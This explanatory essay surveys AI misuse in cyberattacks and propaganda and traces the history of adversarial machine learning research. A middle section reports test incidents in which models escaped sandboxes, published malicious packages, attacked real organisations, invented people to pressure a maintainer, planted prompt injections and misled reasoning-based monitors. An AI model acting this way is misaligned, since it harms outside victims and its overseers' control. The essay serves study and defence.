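Phishing messages trick people into giving away a password or opening a harmful link. Criminals have long known that a message about the victim's own work or interests is more persuasive than a generic one, but writing it takes research. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the research and the writing. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups and recorded how many clicked the link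 in the email they received.

| Who prepared the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody (a generic phishing email) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI did about as well as the experts, but each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for AI alone could have been anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Clicking a link is also only the first step in most frauds. The large difference in the table is between generic and personal emails, and experts could already write personal ones, so the AI's contribution was to save labour. An expert who spent half an hour on each email could send 16 in a working day and, at a 54% click rate, expect about 9 clicks. A criminal who sent 1,000 automated emails with the same success rate could expect about 540.

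The first threat reports by AI companies described similar savings. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year but had seen no meaningful breakthrough in their ability to create new malware or build large audiences. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google reviewed how government-backed hackers had used its Gemini models. It found that they worked faster, but it saw no new abilities. In November 2025, Google reported malware, some of it still experimental, that contacted a language model while running.

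By 2026, some groups had automated most of a phishing campaign. Anthropic's September report on misuse described a Russian espionage group that used Claude to set up websites, send the emails and watch for victims who fell for them. People intervened mainly to adjust the instructions. The group obtained mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

### Propaganda and surveillance

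An influence operation tries to change public opinion while hiding who is behind it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, on more than 8,000 Americans. Among people who had read nothing, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's claims. Agreement rose to 47.4% among those who read real foreign propaganda and almost as much, to 43.5%, among those who read GPT-3's articles. But the researchers gave people the articles and asked for their opinions straight afterwards, while a real propagandist first has to get people to read them.

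Few of the operations in Anthropic's September report managed this. Anthropic rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category 1 (material confined to one community on one platform) to category 6.

| Operation, as Anthropic describes it | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency serving paying clients | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish company targeting voters in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
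| One person in rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| A Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily material for a radio station and Telegram channels | 4 |

The amount of material had little to do with the size of the audience. The French agency published in about 20 languages, but most of its articles drew hardly any response. The Russian operation reached more people because it controlled a radio station created in 2017 by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. OpenAI had found similarly limited reach in May 2024, when none of the five operations in its first report on the subject rated above category 2.

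These ratings may make influence operations look less effective than they are. AI companies often close the accounts before an operation has built an audience, and they cannot fully track the material after it leaves their systems. They also publish only the cases they catch.

Governments and their contractors have used the same models to watch people. According to Anthropic, one consultant used Claude in place of a team of engineers to do most of the programming for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards in Mali for the state intelligence service. On the consultant's instructions, the system did not require a warrant to write a report on any chosen telephone number. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not stop the finished system, which runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local model.

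### Break-ins run by agents

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers targeted about 30 technology, finance and chemical companies and government bodies. Earlier hackers had asked chatbots for advice or code, but this group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to hacking tools and had it carry out the break-ins. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the agent performed 80–90% of the work, from studying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers.

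Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

Many security specialists were sceptical and complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let other defenders look for the same hackers and check Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, told Ars Technica that he did not believe hackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the agent had made thousands of requests per second. It had made thousands in total, often several per second.

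The 80–90% figure is hard to interpret as well. An agent can make hundreds of routine requests in the time a person takes to choose a target, so the share of work each did may be a poor measure of whose contribution mattered more. The criticism is that outsiders had to rely on a company's own account of the events, which also advertised how capable its product was. None of this shows that the campaign did not happen.

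The September 2026 report is easier to check because it includes indicators for several of the operations. In July, Microsoft had also published its own account of one method used by the Russian espionage group, an attack on hotel guests' wifi. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly connected with Ukraine and its drone suppliers. When a security product recognised the group's malware, its AI agents rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. Defenders slow hackers down by learning to recognise their tools, and this automation makes that less effective.

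Ordinary criminals worked in much the same way. Anthropic describes people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another, a criminal went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

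According to Anthropic, none of these operations relied on an entirely new technique. The hackers used stolen passwords, phishing and known software flaws, and used AI to do the work. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money from the results. They also directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to the damage. Anthropic says it chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so the report cannot show how common such operations are.

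### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Finding flaws in software is useful to both defenders and criminals. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. An AI model helped them, but a person decided where to look, starting from a similar bug found in 2004, according to a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an outsider read a server's memory or, in some configurations, take control of the server.

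News of the flaws leaked two days before the planned announcement, and PHP's developers rushed out a fix on 21 October. Many people expected mass attacks within hours. Government bodies in several countries, including the Australian agency whose site carried the official advice about the flaws, took websites offline as a precaution.

Five days later, SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no publicly known successful attacks on real organisations. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts. Adel Karimi of the company Perplexity ran decoy servers configured to be easy to take over, and attackers had repeatedly done so. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that hackers had used the flaws against a European government body.

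Evidence of break-ins soon followed. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) says the security company Dream reported 25 compromised firewalls and management servers in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three appeared to belong to networks linked to the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* adds that Palo Alto Networks, which made the firewalls, attributed the attacks to a Chinese-speaking hacker. According to ITPro, there had been millions of attempts by mid-November but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

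Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that at least 32.5 million PHP services were still running a vulnerable version almost a week after the fix, so quick patching does not explain the low number. The number is more likely low because the attack depends on how each server is configured, so no single program works everywhere. According to Kaspersky, another security company, the attackers in one investigation had selected as targets only 240 of the about 19,000 devices that researchers found.

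The count of confirmed break-ins may still rise. An intruder who only reads a server's memory leaves no malicious program behind, and Jamieson O'Reilly, the founder of a security company, told Information Age in *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. It is also unclear how much AI helped the attackers. Some of the later attack programs looked as though AI had helped to write them, but Amazon saw the first attempts on 17 October, four days before the fix, and did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. The researchers' use of AI was not misuse, since they looked for the flaws to get them fixed.

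### Break-ins with no malicious user

In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computers during tests, although nobody had asked them to harm anyone outside the test. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic then described three cases of its own and later found a fourth.

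In Anthropic's tests, supposedly offline simulations with accidental internet access, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional organisation's computers. In its September assessment, Anthropic summarised what followed:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database |
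| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied its users' data and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped once it recognised that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as part of the simulation. In September, it decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the rest of the task, and these copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this biased reasoning. It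 also found the models reckless, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests that July. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards to measure the most they could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

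The set-up explains some of this. The instructions did not forbid deceiving real people, and in some runs an error made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its limits. But the model also went outside the exercise in some runs where it had everything it needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. They went back to the point just before it submitted the malicious code, edited its summary of the work so far, and let it continue with simulated tools that could not reach the real internet. Even with 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, the model attacked in every trial. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. After they added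 a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though less strongly. The models differed more in Anthropic's own replays. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three others, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Some of the improvement in newer models may be misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but that it mentioned more often in its reasoning that someone might be testing its behaviour.

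Rescorla notes that specialists usually class misbehaviour as a security problem if malicious input caused it and as a safety problem if not, though the line can blur. By that rule, these break-ins were safety failures rather than attacks on an AI system, because nobody was trying to turn the models against their operators. They were not misuse either, because the testers wanted a break-in only on a simulated network, and a model that goes on to attack an outside organisation is not working as built. The organisations affected still had to respond as they would to any hacker.

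The AISI case is harder to classify because Mythos 5 also planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. For the owner of such an assistant, this would have been an ordinary prompt injection, and the same defences would apply whether a person or a stray agent had written it.

The company running the stray agent, however, has no malicious user to ban, and reading the agent's reasoning may not be enough to catch it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, those that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. Monitors designed to block dangerous actions as they happened caught this behaviour reliably. AISI is adding live monitoring to its own tests and now requires a specific reason before it gives an agent internet access.

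## How the research field grew and how well it matched real attacks

Two groups of researchers studied attacks on learning systems, at first with little contact. The first group worked on computer security. It included Dalvi, Domingos and Lowd, who published their work on spam filters while at the University of Washington, and Meek at Microsoft. From 2006, Barreno, Nelson and others at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted the possible attacks into categories. Biggio, Roli and their colleagues at the University of Cagliari worked on the same problems, and Nelson co-wrote Biggio's 2012 paper on poisoning. The second group, mostly at Google and New York University, studied deep neural networks and produced the "ostrich" pictures of December 2013.

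### When the field began

Biggio and Roli call 2014 a "wrong start date" and trace the field to Dalvi's 2004 paper. By 2014, security researchers already had regular meetings. They held a workshop in 2007 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and another in 2013 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. AISec, their workshop series on AI and security, reached its tenth edition in 2017. Deep learning researchers also attended NIPS, so they could have known about the earlier work.

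Biggio and Roli also argue that the newcomers rediscovered earlier findings, such as the many-step gradient attack. Some of those findings were their own, so they have an interest in saying this, but prominent members of the other group have agreed with them. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini wrote that his 2016 paper with Wagner had wrongly made the field seem to begin in 2014, and that some much older papers were titled "Adversarial Machine Learning". Carlini's reading list for newcomers starts with Biggio's 2013 paper. Gilmer and colleagues, who included Szegedy's co-author Goodfellow, accepted that most work on defending against small changes had developed without close links to the earlier research.

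People who start the field's history with Szegedy often make a narrower claim. For example, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces only the academic study of "adversarial examples" against neural networks to Szegedy. That is right about the name and about deep networks, but Biggio and colleagues had evaded simpler neural networks a few months earlier.

The groups asked different questions, so they measured different things. Szegedy's group, which was studying what networks learn, measured the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. Biggio's group wanted to know how badly a system would fail as attackers gained more freedom. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting a model's accuracy against the size of the change the attacker may make.

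They did this for the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. The system had learned to recognise 28 objects, and one version left pictures unclassified if they looked too unlike its training examples. This helped against small changes, but with larger ones the network's internal description of an altered picture matched that of the object the attacker had chosen, even though the picture still looked nothing like that object to a person. A test that used only the smallest successful changes could have made this defence look sound.

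Research on attacking learned classifiers had begun by 2004, and Szegedy's paper made it popular. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives the same account. Publication counts show how much research followed Szegedy's paper.

| Date of count | Papers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 2017 | Over 150 in two years | Biggio and Roli |
| November 2019 | Over 1,000 in total | Carlini's list |
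| August 2021 | Over 3,000 since the first survey of the subject | *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) |
| September 2025 | 13,697 in total | Carlini's list |
| September 2026 | 2,806 more in just under a year | Waseda University |

The last figure is about eight papers a day. Carlini stopped updating the list in September 2025, and Waseda University's *New pages* explains that the continuation uses a classifier trained on Carlini's choices. The classifier also includes papers on jailbreaks, poisoning and prompt injection, so the count no longer covers only altered inputs. These counts all rely at least partly on preprints, which security researchers seldom posted in the 2000s, so they probably understate the early work and are good evidence of when the subject became popular, but not of when it began.

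### Rules that real attackers do not follow

By 2018, most new papers on defences tested the same situation, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen image, may change it by no more than a fixed distance, and succeeds if the model then mislabels it. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty papers and compared them with what real attackers can do. They sorted attackers by what each attacker is free to submit.

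| What the attacker may submit | Real or plausible case |
|---|---|
| A version that people cannot distinguish from a given original | None found |
| Any version that keeps the original's content | Pirated film of a boxing match |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam and malware |
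| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most defence papers came closest to the first row. Even there, the distance limit was a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel alters many pixel values, so it counts as a large change, but people can hardly see it.

Malware authors can rewrite or encrypt the whole program, provided it still works, so they don't start from a random malicious file and change as little as possible. Someone impersonating an employee at a guarded entrance would do better with a realistic mask than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used the standard rules to secure a real system.

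The papers were also unreliable by their own standard. By mid-2018, Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Gilmer and colleagues objected to calling the results security, but not to studying small changes for other reasons, such as understanding how models work.

### What companies worried about

Companies were paying little attention to any of this. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), a team at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each one they spoke to a machine learning developer and someone responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing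 and ordinary malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

Almost none of the organizations had suitable tools. The paper gives the number without them as 25 of 28 in one place and 22 of 25 in another, apparently because three government bodies did not give a usable answer. Because large companies had released the popular free software for building models, many security staff assumed it already protected against attacks.

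Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would hurt each organisation most.

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Copying the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoors | 4 |
| Finding out whose data was in the training set | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |

These add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one. Adversarial examples, the most popular subject among researchers, ranked last among the attacks chosen, and nobody chose physical adversarial examples such as altered stop signs. The researchers suggest that few of these organisations had cars or drones to protect, and that Tay's fame may explain the fear of poisoning. The answers therefore show what people feared, not how often attacks happened. The sample was also small, contained no start-ups and came mostly from the US and Europe.

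Apruzzese and colleagues list four later studies, from 2021 and 2022, with similar results. In one, developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. Another found that 41% of the machine-learning mobile apps it examined did not protect their models at all.

### What attackers did

Kathrin Grosse presented another of these surveys at a Dagstuhl seminar in July 2022. She had asked practitioners about defences against attacks on machine learning, and they generally answered, "Why do so?" Several people from industry at the seminar said that real attackers guess. Giovanni Apruzzese and Fabio Pierazzi decided to check whether this was true, working with co-authors from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company.

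Their paper first describes the four-layer system Facebook uses to stop spam. The first layer looks for automated activity, and the second checks whether an account obtained its access honestly. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using the kind of deep learning model that researchers usually attack. A spammer has to get past all four and usually can't tell which layer blocked a post. Sending thousands of test queries, as many published attacks do, would set off the first layer.

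The researchers then looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages. A security company gave them data from its detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had used simple tricks, often several at once. They had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20, and some had misspelt "password".

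None of this required a gradient, but the study could easily have missed attacks that did, so the paper's title goes further than its evidence. The study covered only pages that left the detector uncertain. A skilled attacker would try to make the detector confident that a page was harmless, as Biggio's attacks of 2013 did, and such a page would never have reached the sample. It is also very hard to tell from a finished page how someone made it. In a talk in February 2023, Apruzzese's answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

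The paper also examined a 2021 contest in which people altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page. The organisers ranked these teams by how few queries they made, which researchers often use to measure the effort an attack takes.

| Rank | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, who finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Not published |
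| 3 | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

Ranking the methods by human time might almost reverse the order. The winners spent less than the full 42 days working, because they deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, a criminal free to choose would probably prefer the third or fourth method.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only deep learning and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network break-ins. One in five tested a real system. More than a quarter did not mention costs, and only three papers gave a figure in money.

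### The case for studying the worst case

Researchers who assume a very capable attacker reply that if defenders wait for real attacks, people will be harmed before the defenders act. Biggio and Roli call waiting reactive and point out that it can't stop an attack that nobody has seen before. They want designers to simulate attacks before releasing a system. Difficult techniques can also become easy, as when criminals began selling kits that let unskilled people set up phishing sites.

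Another reply is that a gradient only makes the search faster. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same strategy by making random changes and keeping the best. If so, a gradient attack in the laboratory can reveal a weakness that such an attacker might also find. Biggio's group has tested this kind of search on Windows malware. According to Biggio's October 2025 talk, they inserted harmless pieces of other programs by trial and error, and the altered files got past some commercial antivirus products.

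The reply is weaker where attackers can neither see the model nor query it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about software that watches a network for break-ins. Attackers also can't change one measurement independently of the others, because sending more packets, for example, also increases the amount of data. The paper concludes that the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits in such systems.

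Apruzzese and colleagues accept that testing against an all-knowing attacker is legitimate research, but they think a company should first estimate how likely an attack is, based on what it would cost and earn the attacker, and then how much damage it would do. A defence is worth buying only if it costs much less than the expected loss. By that reasoning, gradient attacks deserve more attention when attackers can download the target model or one close to it, as they now can with open-weight language models.

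### Attacks in use by 2026

In August 2025, Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the US reviewed attacks on the software around AI models. Their paper, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describes two that had really happened. Many developers share models as pickle files, which can contain commands that run when someone opens them. In early 2024, security researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and others were still turning up there a year later.

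The other attack targeted PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, whose test versions included a component called torchtriton. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the public library PyPI. The standard installer gave priority to the public version, so developers received the fake one, which sent their usernames and private files to the attacker.

Smith and Ingram conclude that such attacks are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker can access the software. They cite Apruzzese's paper for this, so their conclusion is not independent confirmation. Both cases were also intrusions rather than attacks on a model, and the same methods work against developers who don't work on AI.

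The best-documented real attacks on models in 2025 and 2026 were also simple. People jailbroke chatbots with written prompts, used false accounts to distill Claude, and published pages for chatbots to repeat. Someone put a destructive prompt into Amazon's coding tool. There is no well-documented case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a major commercial language model through its training data. Such a backdoor might go unnoticed, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

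Research came before real attacks in some of these cases and after them in others. Greshake and colleagues warned about instructions hidden in outside content two years before the Amazon case. But users were sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT before researchers had explained why they worked, and spammers were misspelling words before Dalvi wrote about filters.

### Catalogues, red teams and institutes

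Kumar and colleagues had asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, modelled on the one MITRE keeps of hackers' methods. Microsoft, MITRE and several other organisations published one in October 2020, and MITRE renamed it ATLAS the following year. It breaks attacks into steps and illustrates them with cases. In one, two people in China got past a tax office's face recognition by giving it videos made from photographs instead of a live camera feed, and collected about $77 million through false invoices. ATLAS is useful for planning defences, but it mixes crimes with researchers' exercises, so counting its entries would not show how common an attack is. Its accounts are also no more reliable than the public sources they draw on, as its entry on Tay shows.

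The AI Incident Database, public since 2020, collects reports of harm, intended or not. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched its more than 1,600 reports and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These numbers probably understate how many attacks occurred, because journalists rarely use such terms. Successful evasion also seldom makes the news, since a person who receives a phishing email doesn't know which filter failed to stop it.

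Kumar's team also wanted weaknesses in AI systems to get public identification numbers and severity scores, as other software flaws do. They expected scoring to be difficult, and in 2025 EchoLeak did receive conflicting scores.

Large companies meanwhile set up red teams, groups that attack their employer's systems with permission. Kumar and colleagues credited Facebook with the first AI red team, although Microsoft now dates its own to 2018. In January 2025, Microsoft's team reported on its tests of more than 100 generative AI products and, like Apruzzese, found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones. Red teams can see systems that outsiders cannot, but their employers decide what to publish.

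Public contests have more open results. In August 2023, over 2,000 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to get harmful or false answers from eight companies' language models. Contests record failed attempts, which real attackers never report, as well as successful ones. But contestants play for the prize, which can make them act differently from real attackers. The winners of the phishing contest, for example, limited their queries, which a criminal might not have done.

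NIST's taxonomies give all these groups a common vocabulary. The agency circulated a first draft in 2019 and published full editions in 2024 and 2025. The taxonomies list kinds of attack and defence but don't measure how often they occur.

Governments began testing models after November 2023, when Britain and the US each announced an AI Safety Institute. These institutes can examine models before release. They can also compare models from different companies, which no company's red team can easily do. But they depend largely on developers for access, and a test before release can't show how criminals will use the model afterwards.

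### Security and safety

The early studies of practice had a narrow scope. Kumar and colleagues left out failures with no attacker, such as a system that finds an unintended way to score well in training. AI safety specialists studied those failures, largely separately from the people who worked on spam and malware. Apruzzese and colleagues left out the use of AI as a weapon, including deepfakes.

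Language models brought these specialists together. Security engineers see a jailbreak as an attack and safety researchers see it as a failure of training, but both may test for it with the same prompts. In February 2025, the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias. The American institute, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. However, the British institute has not studied only human attackers. In 2026 it investigated why Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, which was safety research by Rescorla's definition.

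Results have become harder to interpret as the field has widened. In the October 2025 talk, Biggio described the first 20 years as "toy problems with clear mathematical formulation". He argued that attacks on language models are more realistic, but that researchers have no clear definition of the behaviour they are trying to secure. Counting the altered stop signs that a classifier mislabels is straightforward, but counting successful jailbreaks requires first deciding which answers are harmful. Two laboratories that decide differently will report different success rates for the same model.
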